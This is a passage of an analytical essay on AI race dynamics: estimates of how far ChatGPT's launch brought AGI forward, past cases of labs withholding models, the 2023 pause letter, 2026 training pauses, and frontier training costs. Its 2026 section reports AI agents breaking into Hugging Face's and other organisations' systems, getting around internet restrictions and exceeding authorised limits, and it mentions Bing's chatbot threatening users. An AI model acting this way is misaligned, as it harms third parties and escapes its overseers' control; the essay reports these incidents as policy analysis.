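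4. Christiano accepted the $10 billion on such a broad definition of investment. It was an increase of only 2 to 5 percent, which he thought would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or less than one week if the increase lasted a single year. Considering everything, he put the effect of the launch at one to four weeks.
5. Habryka replied that this money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending and might count for three to five times as much. He also saw a small chance that the race had made a huge difference. His own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks.

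By the end they differed by a factor of four to eight, and Habryka himself did not think the gap was enormous.

Christiano gave no derivation for the step from percentages to weeks, but a simple model gives similar numbers. If investment grows by a factor of G each year, a permanent increase by a fraction x moves the whole curve forward by

ln(1 + x) / ln(G) years.

With investment doubling every year, an extra 2 to 5 percent speeds up progress by 1.5 to 3.7 weeks. Progress also depends on things that money can't quickly buy, such as experienced researchers, so one to two weeks is a reasonable estimate. If investment grew by only 50 percent a year, the same increase would speed up progress by 2.5 to 6.3 weeks, because the field would take longer to reach that level by itself.

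The estimate depends just as much on total investment. Another participant thought $200 billion to $500 billion was far too high, reasoning that a technology company investing $50 billion a year in AI, at $900,000 per person for salary and equipment, would employ about 55,000 people on AI, when the largest companies had only 100,000 to 200,000 employees each. This participant suggested $50 billion for the major companies together. If that were nearly all the investment, an extra $10 billion would be 20 percent, and the formula would give a delay of almost 14 weeks with investment doubling yearly. But Habryka had defended the $10 billion as a modest share of a much larger total, so a smaller total would also make the $10 billion harder to believe.

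Christiano at first objected to Habryka's way of assigning credit. He argued that someone could make an equally good case for the transformer, Microsoft's money, Google's caution or GPT-3, and that the effects would soon add up to more than the total variation to be explained. He later withdrew part of this objection because, when events are independent, their variances add up rather than their effects. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent events can each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

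### Would the same investment have come anyway?

Much of the remaining gap depends on the answer. Christiano thought that ChatGPT caused a stir because people had not noticed how good language models already were. They would have found out anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. On this view, the launch brought investment forward but created little of it. If an extra $10 billion a year of investment starts three and a half months early, the total gain is about $3 billion.

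Christiano has the better argument, since OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before it launched ChatGPT. But GPT-4 might have made less of an impression without the audience ChatGPT had built. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application on record. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when he saw that figure.

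They also disagreed about whether ChatGPT needed RLHF. Christiano thought OpenAI could have fine-tuned the model on examples of good conversations instead and got nearly the same reception. He pointed out that OpenAI already offered two versions of GPT-3.5, one trained on examples and one with RLHF, and that the second seemed only modestly better. Habryka replied that examples alone would not reliably stop a chatbot from saying embarrassing things, which had been the main problem with earlier chatbots.

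Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some of its users in February 2023, is a poor test of what a careful developer could have done without RLHF. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behavior as proof that the alternatives to RLHF were not commercially viable. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. The Bing chatbot kept repeating itself, while Google's LaMDA, which was trained without RLHF, did not.

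Habryka's other evidence was that no laboratory focused on capabilities, apart from OpenAI and its offshoot Anthropic, had set up RLHF between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. This was not quite right, because in September 2022 DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. But one of the senior researchers behind it, Irving, had started OpenAI's team for RLHF on language models in 2018. Sparrow shows that OpenAI was no longer the only laboratory that could have built a ChatGPT, but not that DeepMind would have arrived at the method independently.

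### From an earlier product to an earlier AGI

In a later exchange, in mid-2023, a critic of Anthropic guessed that the company's existence over the previous nine months had brought AGI forward by three to five months. The critic reasoned that OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without a close competitor, and had then felt pressure to add features. The critic also argued that one more competitor made a large difference because hardly anyone else was near the frontier.

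Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy who is married to Anthropic's president, disagreed. He doubted that a product arriving some months early meant AGI would arrive the same number of months early. He argued that the leading developers already had enough money to go at nearly full speed, and that if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, researchers would have kept working and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came.

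Their disagreement comes down to p, the share of a delay to a product or a model that carries over to AGI. If the product or model is delayed by D, AGI is delayed by p × D. If investors and new researchers need a fixed amount of time after the first big success, p is close to 1. If they respond to how capable the best model is, regardless of when the first success happened, p is close to 0. Karnofsky expected something in between. The critic thought p was at least 1, because early investment attracts further investment and the effects compound.

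*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 post by the London AI safety company Conjecture, makes a similar claim about compounding. It argues that progress looks exponential for a while, and that moving the curve up slightly at an early stage can bring disaster significantly closer. But exponential growth doesn't work this way. If capability grows as e^(gt), multiplying it by 1 + x brings every later milestone forward by the same amount of time, ln(1 + x)/g, even though the absolute gap in capability widens.

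Compounding is possible if growth is faster than exponential. On a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date, a 1 percent gain saves about ten weeks when that date is 20 years off and under three weeks when it is five years off. Even then, a step that would have come three months later saves only three months. For p to exceed 1, the early step has to cause something that would otherwise have happened much later or not at all, such as a new competitor entering the field.

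Christiano thought one half was a plausible value for p. He argued that if AI looks a year more advanced today, AGI comes about half a year sooner, because other things that drive progress can't be hurried as much. Chips still have to improve, people have to train as researchers, and companies have to build products.

### If the leading companies had closed

The longest estimate came from a LessWrong commenter, who thought AGI might take a few decades longer if OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all shut down at the end of 2023. The commenter wrote that their founders had believed in AGI when it was an embarrassing subject, while other companies would scale up language models without a plan for going further. The commenter compared this to stopping the Manhattan Project before anyone else had realised that an atomic bomb was possible.

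Others in the discussion named Meta and Inflection AI, a startup with a large stock of chips, as obvious successors. They also expected staff from the closed companies to start new ones. The commenter doubted that these people would find each other and raise billions, particularly if the closures had made investors less enthusiastic. Later events partly support each side. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024, but Meta released an open-weight model the same year that was roughly as good as GPT-4.

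The most general objection was that no single inventor matters much. Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office just ahead of a rival with a telephone, and one participant believed that AI had likewise arrived as early as the available hardware allowed. That is doubtful, given how much computing DeepMind was already using for Go in 2017. The objection is stronger for 2023, because ChatGPT had by then shown investors everywhere what language models could do, and they would still have known this after three companies closed. A delay of decades therefore seems very unlikely, although it would have been less far-fetched if the same companies had closed in 2018.

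The table sets out what each guess removes and what it measures the delay to.

| What is removed | Delay to | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chatbot releases | similar releases by Google and others | about 6 months (participant under Critch's post) |
| Rivals' knowledge of GPT-3 | DeepMind's and Google's large models | 6 months, range 1 to 18 (Cottier) |
| OpenAI's scaling of GPT-2 and its work on RLHF | a chatbot like ChatGPT | 3 to 7 years (commenter under Critch's post) |
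| Christiano's work at OpenAI | powerful AI | a few days (Christiano) |
| The ChatGPT launch | AGI | 1 to 4 weeks (Christiano) |
| The ChatGPT launch | AGI | 8 to 16 weeks (Habryka) |
| Anthropic | AGI | 3 to 5 months (Karnofsky's critic) |
| OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, from late 2023 | AGI | perhaps a few decades (LessWrong commenter) |

Only Christiano and Habryka gave numbers for the same event and the same end point. Someone could believe both that ChatGPT's launch moved the arrival of AGI by two weeks and that, without OpenAI, nobody would have had such a chatbot until 2026.

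### Does a delay last?

Computing gets cheaper during a delay, so developers can then progress faster and make up some of the lost time.

Cottier's first estimate of the cost of GPT-3's final training run was $12 million. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run would cost $3 million in 2024. If nobody had trained such a model by then, a developer willing to spend $12 million could skip GPT-3 and start with a model that uses four times as much computing.

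Without the delay, training compute might have grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, reaching roughly 280 times GPT-3's level in 2024. The late starters begin that year at 4 times GPT-3's level, so their compute has to grow by a further factor of 70. At 4.1 a year this takes three years, so they catch up to the 2024 level in 2027. The delay therefore shrinks from four years for the first model to three years for the later one.

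More of the delay is lost if people hurry to catch up. If success brings in money so quickly that computing grows 12-fold a year, the late starters need only about 1.7 years, and more than half the delay is gone. In this example, p is 0.75 at the ordinary pace and about 0.43 at the faster one, close to Christiano's one half.

Better methods could increase the overhang in the same way, if researchers kept finding them for other purposes. But many of the improvements came from people working on language models, who would have had less to work on. Language models also created much of the demand for the newest AI chips, so chips might have improved more slowly without them. For both reasons, a calculation with fixed trends overestimates the overhang.

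Christiano used overhang to defend RLHF. If developers had avoided RLHF, he argued, people would have underestimated their models for longer and then changed their minds abruptly. He also preferred that the training runs for the first transformative systems cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because spending that is already high has less room to increase suddenly.

Conjecture replied that using up an overhang requires discovering new capabilities, which is itself a form of acceleration. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on OpenAI's models, knew the technique a few years before the laboratories adopted it, and Conjecture thought this delay drastically slowed progress. Christiano doubted that the delay had much effect, because he thought the technique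 became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it, around the time of Google's PaLM in 2022. If he is right about the timing, chain-of-thought prompting is a weak example for either side, since the models of 2020 had little hidden ability for it to bring out.

One writer has imagined an alternative history in which OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic never exist and nobody worries about AGI. Companies use language models quietly for office work, and the public only learns about them in 2025. By then chips are cheap and plentiful, and a model like GPT-4 costs several million dollars instead of a hundred million. By 2027 the field has almost caught up with the fastest forecasts made in the real world. The writer acknowledges that a story is not evidence. Many of the cheap chips, for instance, exist because the writer assumes that ASML's technology spreads to several other firms during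 the pandemic, which did not happen. With the real supply of chips, the field would have caught up more slowly.

### Would the extra years have been useful?

People who want a delay usually want time for research on making AI safe. A participant in the discussion under Critch's post argued that delaying language models would not have provided useful time, because only the time between language models and AGI is useful for preparation. Before these models existed, researchers often pictured AGI as something like a conventional program that pursues a fixed goal completely literally. Language models behave differently, and the participant considered most of the earlier work a dead end.

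The commenter who had guessed 3 to 7 years restated this as a question about intervals, and suspected that language models always come a fairly predictable number of years before AGI, because they are impressive and useful enough to drive its development. If the interval is fixed, a delay of D years moves both dates by D and leaves the preparation time as it was. This is the case p = 1. For other values, a delay to language models alone changes the preparation time by

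−(1 − p) × D.

A four-year delay would then shorten preparation by two years if p is one half, and by all four if AGI's date depends only on the price of computing. The case for worrying most about lost preparation time therefore depends on p being well below 1, but a low p also means that OpenAI's early start did less to bring AGI closer.

Christiano's career offers some support for the claim that useful safety research had to wait. He wrote about training AI on human judgements in 2015, and in 2017 he and his colleagues got the method to work, though not on language models. A prototype with LSTM language models that year was too unpromising to scale up. He had also hoped to test more ambitious methods, in which AI systems debate each other or split up a problem so that people can check the answers. He expected these to work on a fairly small version of GPT-3, but was wrong by about two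 orders of magnitude.

Even so, the 2017 work proved useful, since OpenAI later used RLHF for InstructGPT and ChatGPT. Some of the research done before large language models carried over, and a few more years might have produced more of it. Christiano thought a year of safety work close to AGI is worth much more than an earlier one. In his illustration, speeding up AI by a year now removes a year of preparation and adds back half a year later. If a later year is worth twice as much, the loss and gain cancel out, and a delay would likewise gain nothing. He nevertheless believed by 2023 that faster progress was probably harmful on balance, and put the turning point at around GPT-3.

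Extra years also have uses that don't depend on studying language models. Governments can prepare, and if AGI turns out to be fatal, everyone lives longer, as the commenter with the 3-to-7-year guess pointed out. But Karnofsky noted that policymakers started paying attention to AI largely because of ChatGPT, so without it they would probably have started later too.

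## What happened when developers held models back?

Developers have held back language models at least a dozen times since 2019. In most cases, the public got a model some months later than it could have, while the research behind it continued. Developers have stopped training much less often. The clearest examples are all from 2026, and most were short.

The effect depends on what the developer withholds. If it never trains the model, nobody learns whether the model would have worked. If it trains the model and tells no one, only the developer learns this. If it publishes a full description and withholds only the parameters, rivals can start copying the model at once.

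### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

OpenAI described GPT-2 in a paper in February 2019 but released only the smallest of the model's four versions, with 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It planned a staged release, in which it would put out larger versions one at a time and watch how people used each. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, a version with 355 million parameters came out in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, followed in November, almost nine months after the announcement.

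The plan could work only if nobody else released an equivalent model first. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation, draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research and describes what several such groups did.

A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI took less than two months to build Grover, a similar model that specialised in fake news articles. The team at first kept the largest version off the internet but published its training code. They sent that version to researchers who asked by email, after checking them with little more than a web search for their names. The lead author thought secrecy was more dangerous than release, because researchers could not develop defences against a model they couldn't study.

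In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had copied the full GPT-2 and would release it unless somebody changed his mind. He had never worked with a transformer. The project took him about 200 hours and roughly $43,000 worth of computing, which Google gave him. OpenAI's head of policy talked to him about disinformation, but he still meant to go ahead. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, then told him that GPT-2 itself was not very dangerous but later systems would be, and that the field needed to get used to letting people take their time. Leahy kept his model to himself, and it turned out to be much worse than GPT-2.

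Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a copy on 22 August, two days after OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google. Gokaslan said most of it was wasted, and that a patient person could have trained such a model for under $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model, CTRL, which gave users more control over the text it produced.

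Google had a commercial reason to help. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the company wanted researchers to publish work that ran on its chips, and that GPT-2 was good marketing for those chips, though Google's staff asked the Brown students to release their model quietly. A developer that holds a model back therefore has to worry about firms that sell computing as well as its direct rivals.

OpenAI's restraint influenced other companies, although one pair of students was enough to defeat its purpose. AI21 Labs followed OpenAI's schedule even though it thought the risk was exaggerated. Hugging Face also waited, and Nvidia and Microsoft did not release the parameters of their own larger models. Shevlane thinks companies found it easier to hold back than universities did because companies review papers before publication and employ lawyers and press officers who worry about bad publicity.

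OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for nine months, but similar models were on the public internet after six. The staged release did not slow research, and OpenAI never intended it to. While OpenAI was still withholding the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Nvidia trained one more than five times as large, and Google let anyone download T5, which had 11 billion parameters. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* acknowledged that larger models had come out since August, and explained that the company had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

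People still argue about whether the caution made sense. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in 2025 OpenAI called the caution "outsized" relative to the model's apparent power. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, answered that releasing the model in steps and learning from each one was exactly what OpenAI now recommended. He objected to the suggestion that people need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before acting on a concern. Few developers would hold a model back under that standard, since most evidence of harm appears only after release.

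### Larger models were harder to copy

Withholding the parameters delayed copying for much longer with GPT-3 than with GPT-2. OpenAI has never released GPT-3's parameters, and outside researchers could not obtain a copy of that size until Meta's OPT-175B, 23 months after GPT-3's announcement. A student with a sponsor could afford to copy GPT-2, but copying GPT-3 took the resources of a company or a large collaboration.

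Leahy later helped found EleutherAI, which stopped at 20 billion parameters in February 2022, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. It stopped partly because it was short of chips and partly to avoid speeding up the field. Stopping made little visible difference, because Meta offered OPT-175B to researchers three months later, and anyone could download BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, from July.

DeepMind went further than OpenAI had by publishing nothing about Gopher for a year after training it, so rivals could not learn from the model. But by the time DeepMind described Gopher in December 2021, Microsoft and Nvidia had already announced a model almost twice as large. DeepMind's secrecy may have deprived some developers of another reason to scale up, but GPT-3 was already a good reason to do so.

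### Google's unreleased chatbots

Google had a working chatbot almost three years before ChatGPT. Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer, had started it as a side project, and the company described it under the name Meena in January 2020. *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* (2023), a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Fox Business, reports that the team wanted to release Meena at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leadership refused because it judged that the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

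Noam Shazeer, one of the eight people who developed the transformer, then joined the project. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed recorded conversations with LaMDA at the company's annual conference in May 2021, but Google did not let the public use it. A year later the company considered releasing it at the same conference. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who believed LaMDA was sentient, said Google dropped the plan after his claims caused controversy inside the company.

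Safety was only one reason developers held models back. Years of controversy over Google's AI work had left executives worried that a public demonstration could damage the company's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of parent company Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in annual revenue. Some employees were also uneasy because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had provoked into supporting Hitler in 2016. Illia Polosukhin, another of the transformer's developers, told CNBC that OpenAI "had very little to lose". A large public company had to worry about its chatbot's first inappropriate answer. In November 2022, for example, Meta took down the public demonstration of its scientific language model Galactica after three days of criticism.

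Jakob Uszkoreit, who first proposed the approach behind the transformer, believes Google could have moved much sooner and realistically had GPT-3, or even GPT-3.5, in 2019 or perhaps 2020. This is plausible for GPT-3, given how much computing power Google put into Meena. GPT-3.5 in 2019 is harder to believe, because OpenAI needed GPT-3 and two more years of work on human feedback to build it. Google was also slow partly because people there doubted the technology, which is different from choosing to hold it back. Around the time of the transformer paper, Shazeer proposed replacing Google's search index with a huge transformer, and even one of his co-authors thought the idea was ridiculous.

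LaMDA is the better example of a finished product that a company withheld. Mustafa Suleyman, who worked at Google at the time and now leads Microsoft's consumer AI, called it "ChatGPT before ChatGPT", according to ITPro's *LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT*. If Google had launched LaMDA when Pichai demonstrated it, the public would have had a capable chatbot 18 months earlier.

Launching Meena early would probably have mattered much less. Facebook released a chatbot called BlenderBot in April 2020, three months after Google described Meena, and reported that people preferred it to Meena. The public could download BlenderBot, but hardly anyone outside the field noticed. A chatbot apparently had to reach a certain quality before its release could set off a race.

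Google became less cautious when it faced competition. De Freitas and Shazeer left in late 2021 and founded Character, which released its own chatbots the following year. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, less than ten weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and opened it to the public in March. Fox Business reports that Google now wanted to get Bard to testers even if it wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement.

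### Claude and GPT-4

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company first used Claude for safety research, and began offering it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic also generally did not publish research that would make models more capable.

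Dario Amodei gave the reason more bluntly in a February 2026 podcast reported by NDTV. Anthropic feared that a launch would start an arms race and leave too little time to make such systems safe, so it waited until somebody else had started the race. Amodei thinks that "probably the world gained a few months" and that Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI as a result.

Amodei's estimate fits the dates. ChatGPT came out six to nine months after Anthropic trained Claude, and Anthropic would have needed some of that time to prepare a product. The delay could easily have been longer, since Willison recalls that OpenAI almost didn't launch ChatGPT. But it may also have been shorter than Amodei thinks. A participant in an online discussion was about 30 percent confident that someone had seen a demonstration of Claude and that this had encouraged OpenAI to build ChatGPT. Nobody has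 confirmed this. If it is true, news of Claude got out through ordinary conversations between people in the same small field.

GPT-4 gets less attention as a case of restraint, although OpenAI held it back for longer than rivals took to respond to ChatGPT. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, on 14 March 2023. In between, the company fine-tuned the model and had outside experts look for dangerous behaviour. The *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reports that OpenAI also asked forecasters how the launch might affect competition. They predicted that waiting another six months and announcing the model more quietly would reduce the pressure on rivals to speed up. OpenAI did not wait the extra six months. Microsoft had been running an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing chatbot since February, so some people were already using the model before OpenAI announced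 it.

OpenAI would have needed some of the seven months for ordinary product development even if it had been in a hurry. But no rival matched GPT-4 while OpenAI was testing it, or for most of the following year. Google announced a comparable model, Gemini Ultra, in December 2023 and opened it to the public in February 2024. OpenAI could therefore have taken the further six months without losing its lead.

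### The six-month pause that nobody took

On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key developers, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

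No major developer announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded xAI, an AI company, in the same month. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time.

No company released a model that was clearly better than GPT-4 in the next six months, through the end of September, so the public record looks much as it would have if everyone had complied. But Google said in May that it was training Gemini, which a real pause would have stopped for several months. The signatories asked for verification because outsiders who see only releases cannot tell whether developers are training models.

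The letter's failure is weak evidence that a pause was impossible, since the companies were competing for a new market and the request had no penalty or agreement behind it. A pause by every leading developer would probably have delayed the first models beyond GPT-4 by up to six months, because no outsider was close enough to overtake them in that time.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In March 2023, Anthropic said it planned to develop models beyond certain capability levels only if it could meet safety standards for them. That September, it turned this plan into a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

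Anthropic had also given people the impression of broader restraint. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Amodei had led the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz to believe that Anthropic would not "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The post notes that this was never a hard public commitment and criticizes Anthropic for not saying whether it still applied. By then the company was presenting its models as better than GPT-4. When a company never writes down a norm, it can easily abandon it, and outsiders can hardly tell when it has.

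The written pledge lasted until February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan denied that the company was giving in to market pressure. According to Attack of the Fanboy, he saw little sense in Anthropic stopping, and perhaps becoming irrelevant, while others moved ahead.

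Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the earlier policies focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that chatbots already do. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she describes the change as dropping a "veneer of safety".

Kaplan is relying on premise 4 of the "cat out of the bag" argument, that restraint by one developer changes little. This premise is strongest when several developers are close together, as they were in 2026. But Anthropic was already behind OpenAI when it made its original pledge, so its lack of a lead was not new. Its view of whether others would adopt similar rules had changed, and so had how much it stood to lose by stopping.

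### The pauses of 2026

Within six months of that change, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training, even though competition had not eased. They did so after each had lost control of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

OpenAI was the first developer to hold models back, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Six days after that run restarted, the company began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model.

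Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after that post. Neither company's pause visibly interrupted its releases, though both may have delayed models at an earlier stage.

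OpenAI's second pause was broader. By 25 September it had stopped all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that got around internet restrictions on 20 September (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026), while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. As far as public reports show, it had not announced a restart by 7 October.

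OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

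Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that the Press Trust of India describes, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first. On 7 September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at the top of the index run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, but by the end of the month Claude Opus 5.5 led it. This change shows how little time OpenAI had before a rival moved ahead, although OpenAI's second pause did not cause it, because Anthropic must have trained Claude Opus 5.5 before that pause began.

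### Did restraint change the date or only the winner?

Suppose a developer has finished a model and holds it back for a time P, and the next developer needs a time L to offer something comparable. The public then gets such a model later by whichever is shorter:

delay = min(P, L)

Holding a model back delays the milestone by P or L, whichever is shorter. The developer still comes first if P is shorter; otherwise somebody else does. The table gives rough values of P and L, counted from when the developer had the model or first described it.

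| Case | What the developer withheld | How long (P) | First comparable model from someone else (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, OpenAI, 2019 | largest versions | 9 months | 6 months (Brown students) |
| Meena, Google, 2020 | public access | 38 months, until Bard | 3 months (Facebook) |
| GPT-3, OpenAI, 2020 | parameters | still withheld | 23 months (Meta), probably weaker |
| Gopher, DeepMind, 2020 | publication | 12 months | 10 months (Microsoft and Nvidia) |
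| LaMDA, Google, 2021 | public access | 22 months, until Bard | 18 months (ChatGPT) |
| GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI, 2022 | training beyond 20 billion parameters | no set end | 3 months (Meta) |
| Claude, Anthropic, 2022 | public access | about 12 months | 6 to 9 months (ChatGPT) |
| GPT-4, OpenAI, 2022 | public access | 7 months | 16 to 18 months (Google) |
| Open letter, 2023 | training beyond GPT-4 | 6 months requested, none taken | – |
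| OpenAI, August 2026 | some reinforcement learning | 2 weeks, largest run until 28 August | rivals about level |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | riskier reinforcement learning | several weeks | rivals about level |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | training and tool use of its most capable models | at least 12 days by 7 October | rivals about level |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI, 2026 | public release | no set end | not known |
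| Muse model, Meta, 2026 | public release | not disclosed | not known |

The formula counts all of P as restraint, although developers need some of that time to turn a model into a product. L also depends on what the leader published, since followers such as the Brown students were copying its work.

With those reservations, holding models back did delay their release. The public got GPT-4 up to seven months later than it could have, and a chatbot as good as LaMDA up to 18 months later. Claude was probably delayed by a few months, as Amodei claims. These delays are long for a field in which people describe two companies as neck and neck, and they show that competitors don't always release the same thing almost immediately. Google and Anthropic could each have launched the first widely used chatbot, but they held back and OpenAI launched it instead.

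It is much less clear whether holding models back delayed frontier research. Google continued to improve LaMDA while the public waited, and Anthropic used Claude for its own experiments. A later launch slows research mainly by postponing the investment and competition that a successful product brings. Christiano and Habryka estimate that the extra investment and competition from ChatGPT's launch moved AGI closer by weeks, so holding back a chatbot for a few months may have delayed the most advanced systems by only a few weeks.

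Stopping training should have a larger effect, since an untrained model can't be used even in secret. But the record contains no good test of this. EleutherAI was far behind the frontier when it stopped. OpenAI and Anthropic were near the front in 2026, but each had a rival about level with it, so L was close to zero and a pause by one mostly gave the other a chance to go ahead. OpenAI may have been the only developer with a lead long enough to use, in late 2022 and 2023, and it used seven months of that lead before releasing GPT-4.

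Anthropic's 2026 policy follows the same logic as the formula, because a developer that pauses only when it has a significant lead pauses when that would delay the frontier. But each company has to judge its own lead and has a strong interest in finding it too small to require a pause. Two developers that are exactly level would both keep going under this rule, although they might be far enough ahead of everyone else that pausing together would delay the frontier by months.

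The known cases are also a biased sample. People learn that a company held back a model when the company later releases it, when staff leave and talk about it, or when a rival makes the decision look foolish. If a laboratory had an idea in 2018, decided not to try it and told nobody, that decision would not appear in any table. It could have caused a longer delay than any of the famous ones, because rivals would have had no paper to copy or demonstration to match.

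## What does frontier research cost now, and how many can pay for it?

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *The finances of AI*, a collection of data and estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI. About five developers have computing on anything like this scale. But a hobbyist can train a model as good as GPT-2 for less than $100.

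### From GPT-4 to the latest models

Cottier and colleagues (2024) estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million to buy. The training run itself cost about $40 million, including electricity, because it used up only a small part of the hardware's value. Cottier and Rahman (2024) estimated in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* that the cost of the largest runs was nearly tripling each year.

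The record since then is patchy. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts costs from Epoch's database up to July 2026. The costliest run on the chart cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, or hundreds of millions of dollars. How fast costs have grown depends on when that record was set. Over the full 40 months since GPT-4's release, a tenfold rise is one doubling a year, which would be a slowdown. But the largest run for which Epoch AI gives a figure is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations (some 1,600 times GPT-3's), and xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. If Grok 4 also set the cost record, the rise took only 28 months, and costs doubled about every eight months, as before. The chart may then be flat after Grok 4 only because developers no longer publish enough for outsiders to estimate costs. On the old trend, the largest runs of 2026 would cost more than a billion dollars, but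 no public figure confirms this.

### Experiments and staff

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, basic research, unreleased models, and synthetic data (training material that models generate).

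Denain and Wu then looked at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.AI, which helped to train GLM-130B). Both had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing over a year and Z.ai spent $216 million. To estimate the final runs, Denain and Wu converted each model's training compute C into dollars:

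cost = C ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves, was assumed to be 15 to 35 percent for ordinary training. Final training runs made up 22.6 percent of research computing at MiniMax, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 9.6 percent at OpenAI. Total research computing therefore cost about four to ten times as much as the final runs.

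Cottier and colleagues had estimated this ratio at between 1.2 and 4 for earlier models. The two estimates cover different things, because Denain and Wu count everything a company spends on research in a year, including work on later models.

According to the public prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its first sale of shares, the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, of which only $2.38 billion went on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. That is about $33 million a day, so Anthropic would take about a day and a half to spend the $49 million that Cottier estimates all of GPT-3's computing cost.

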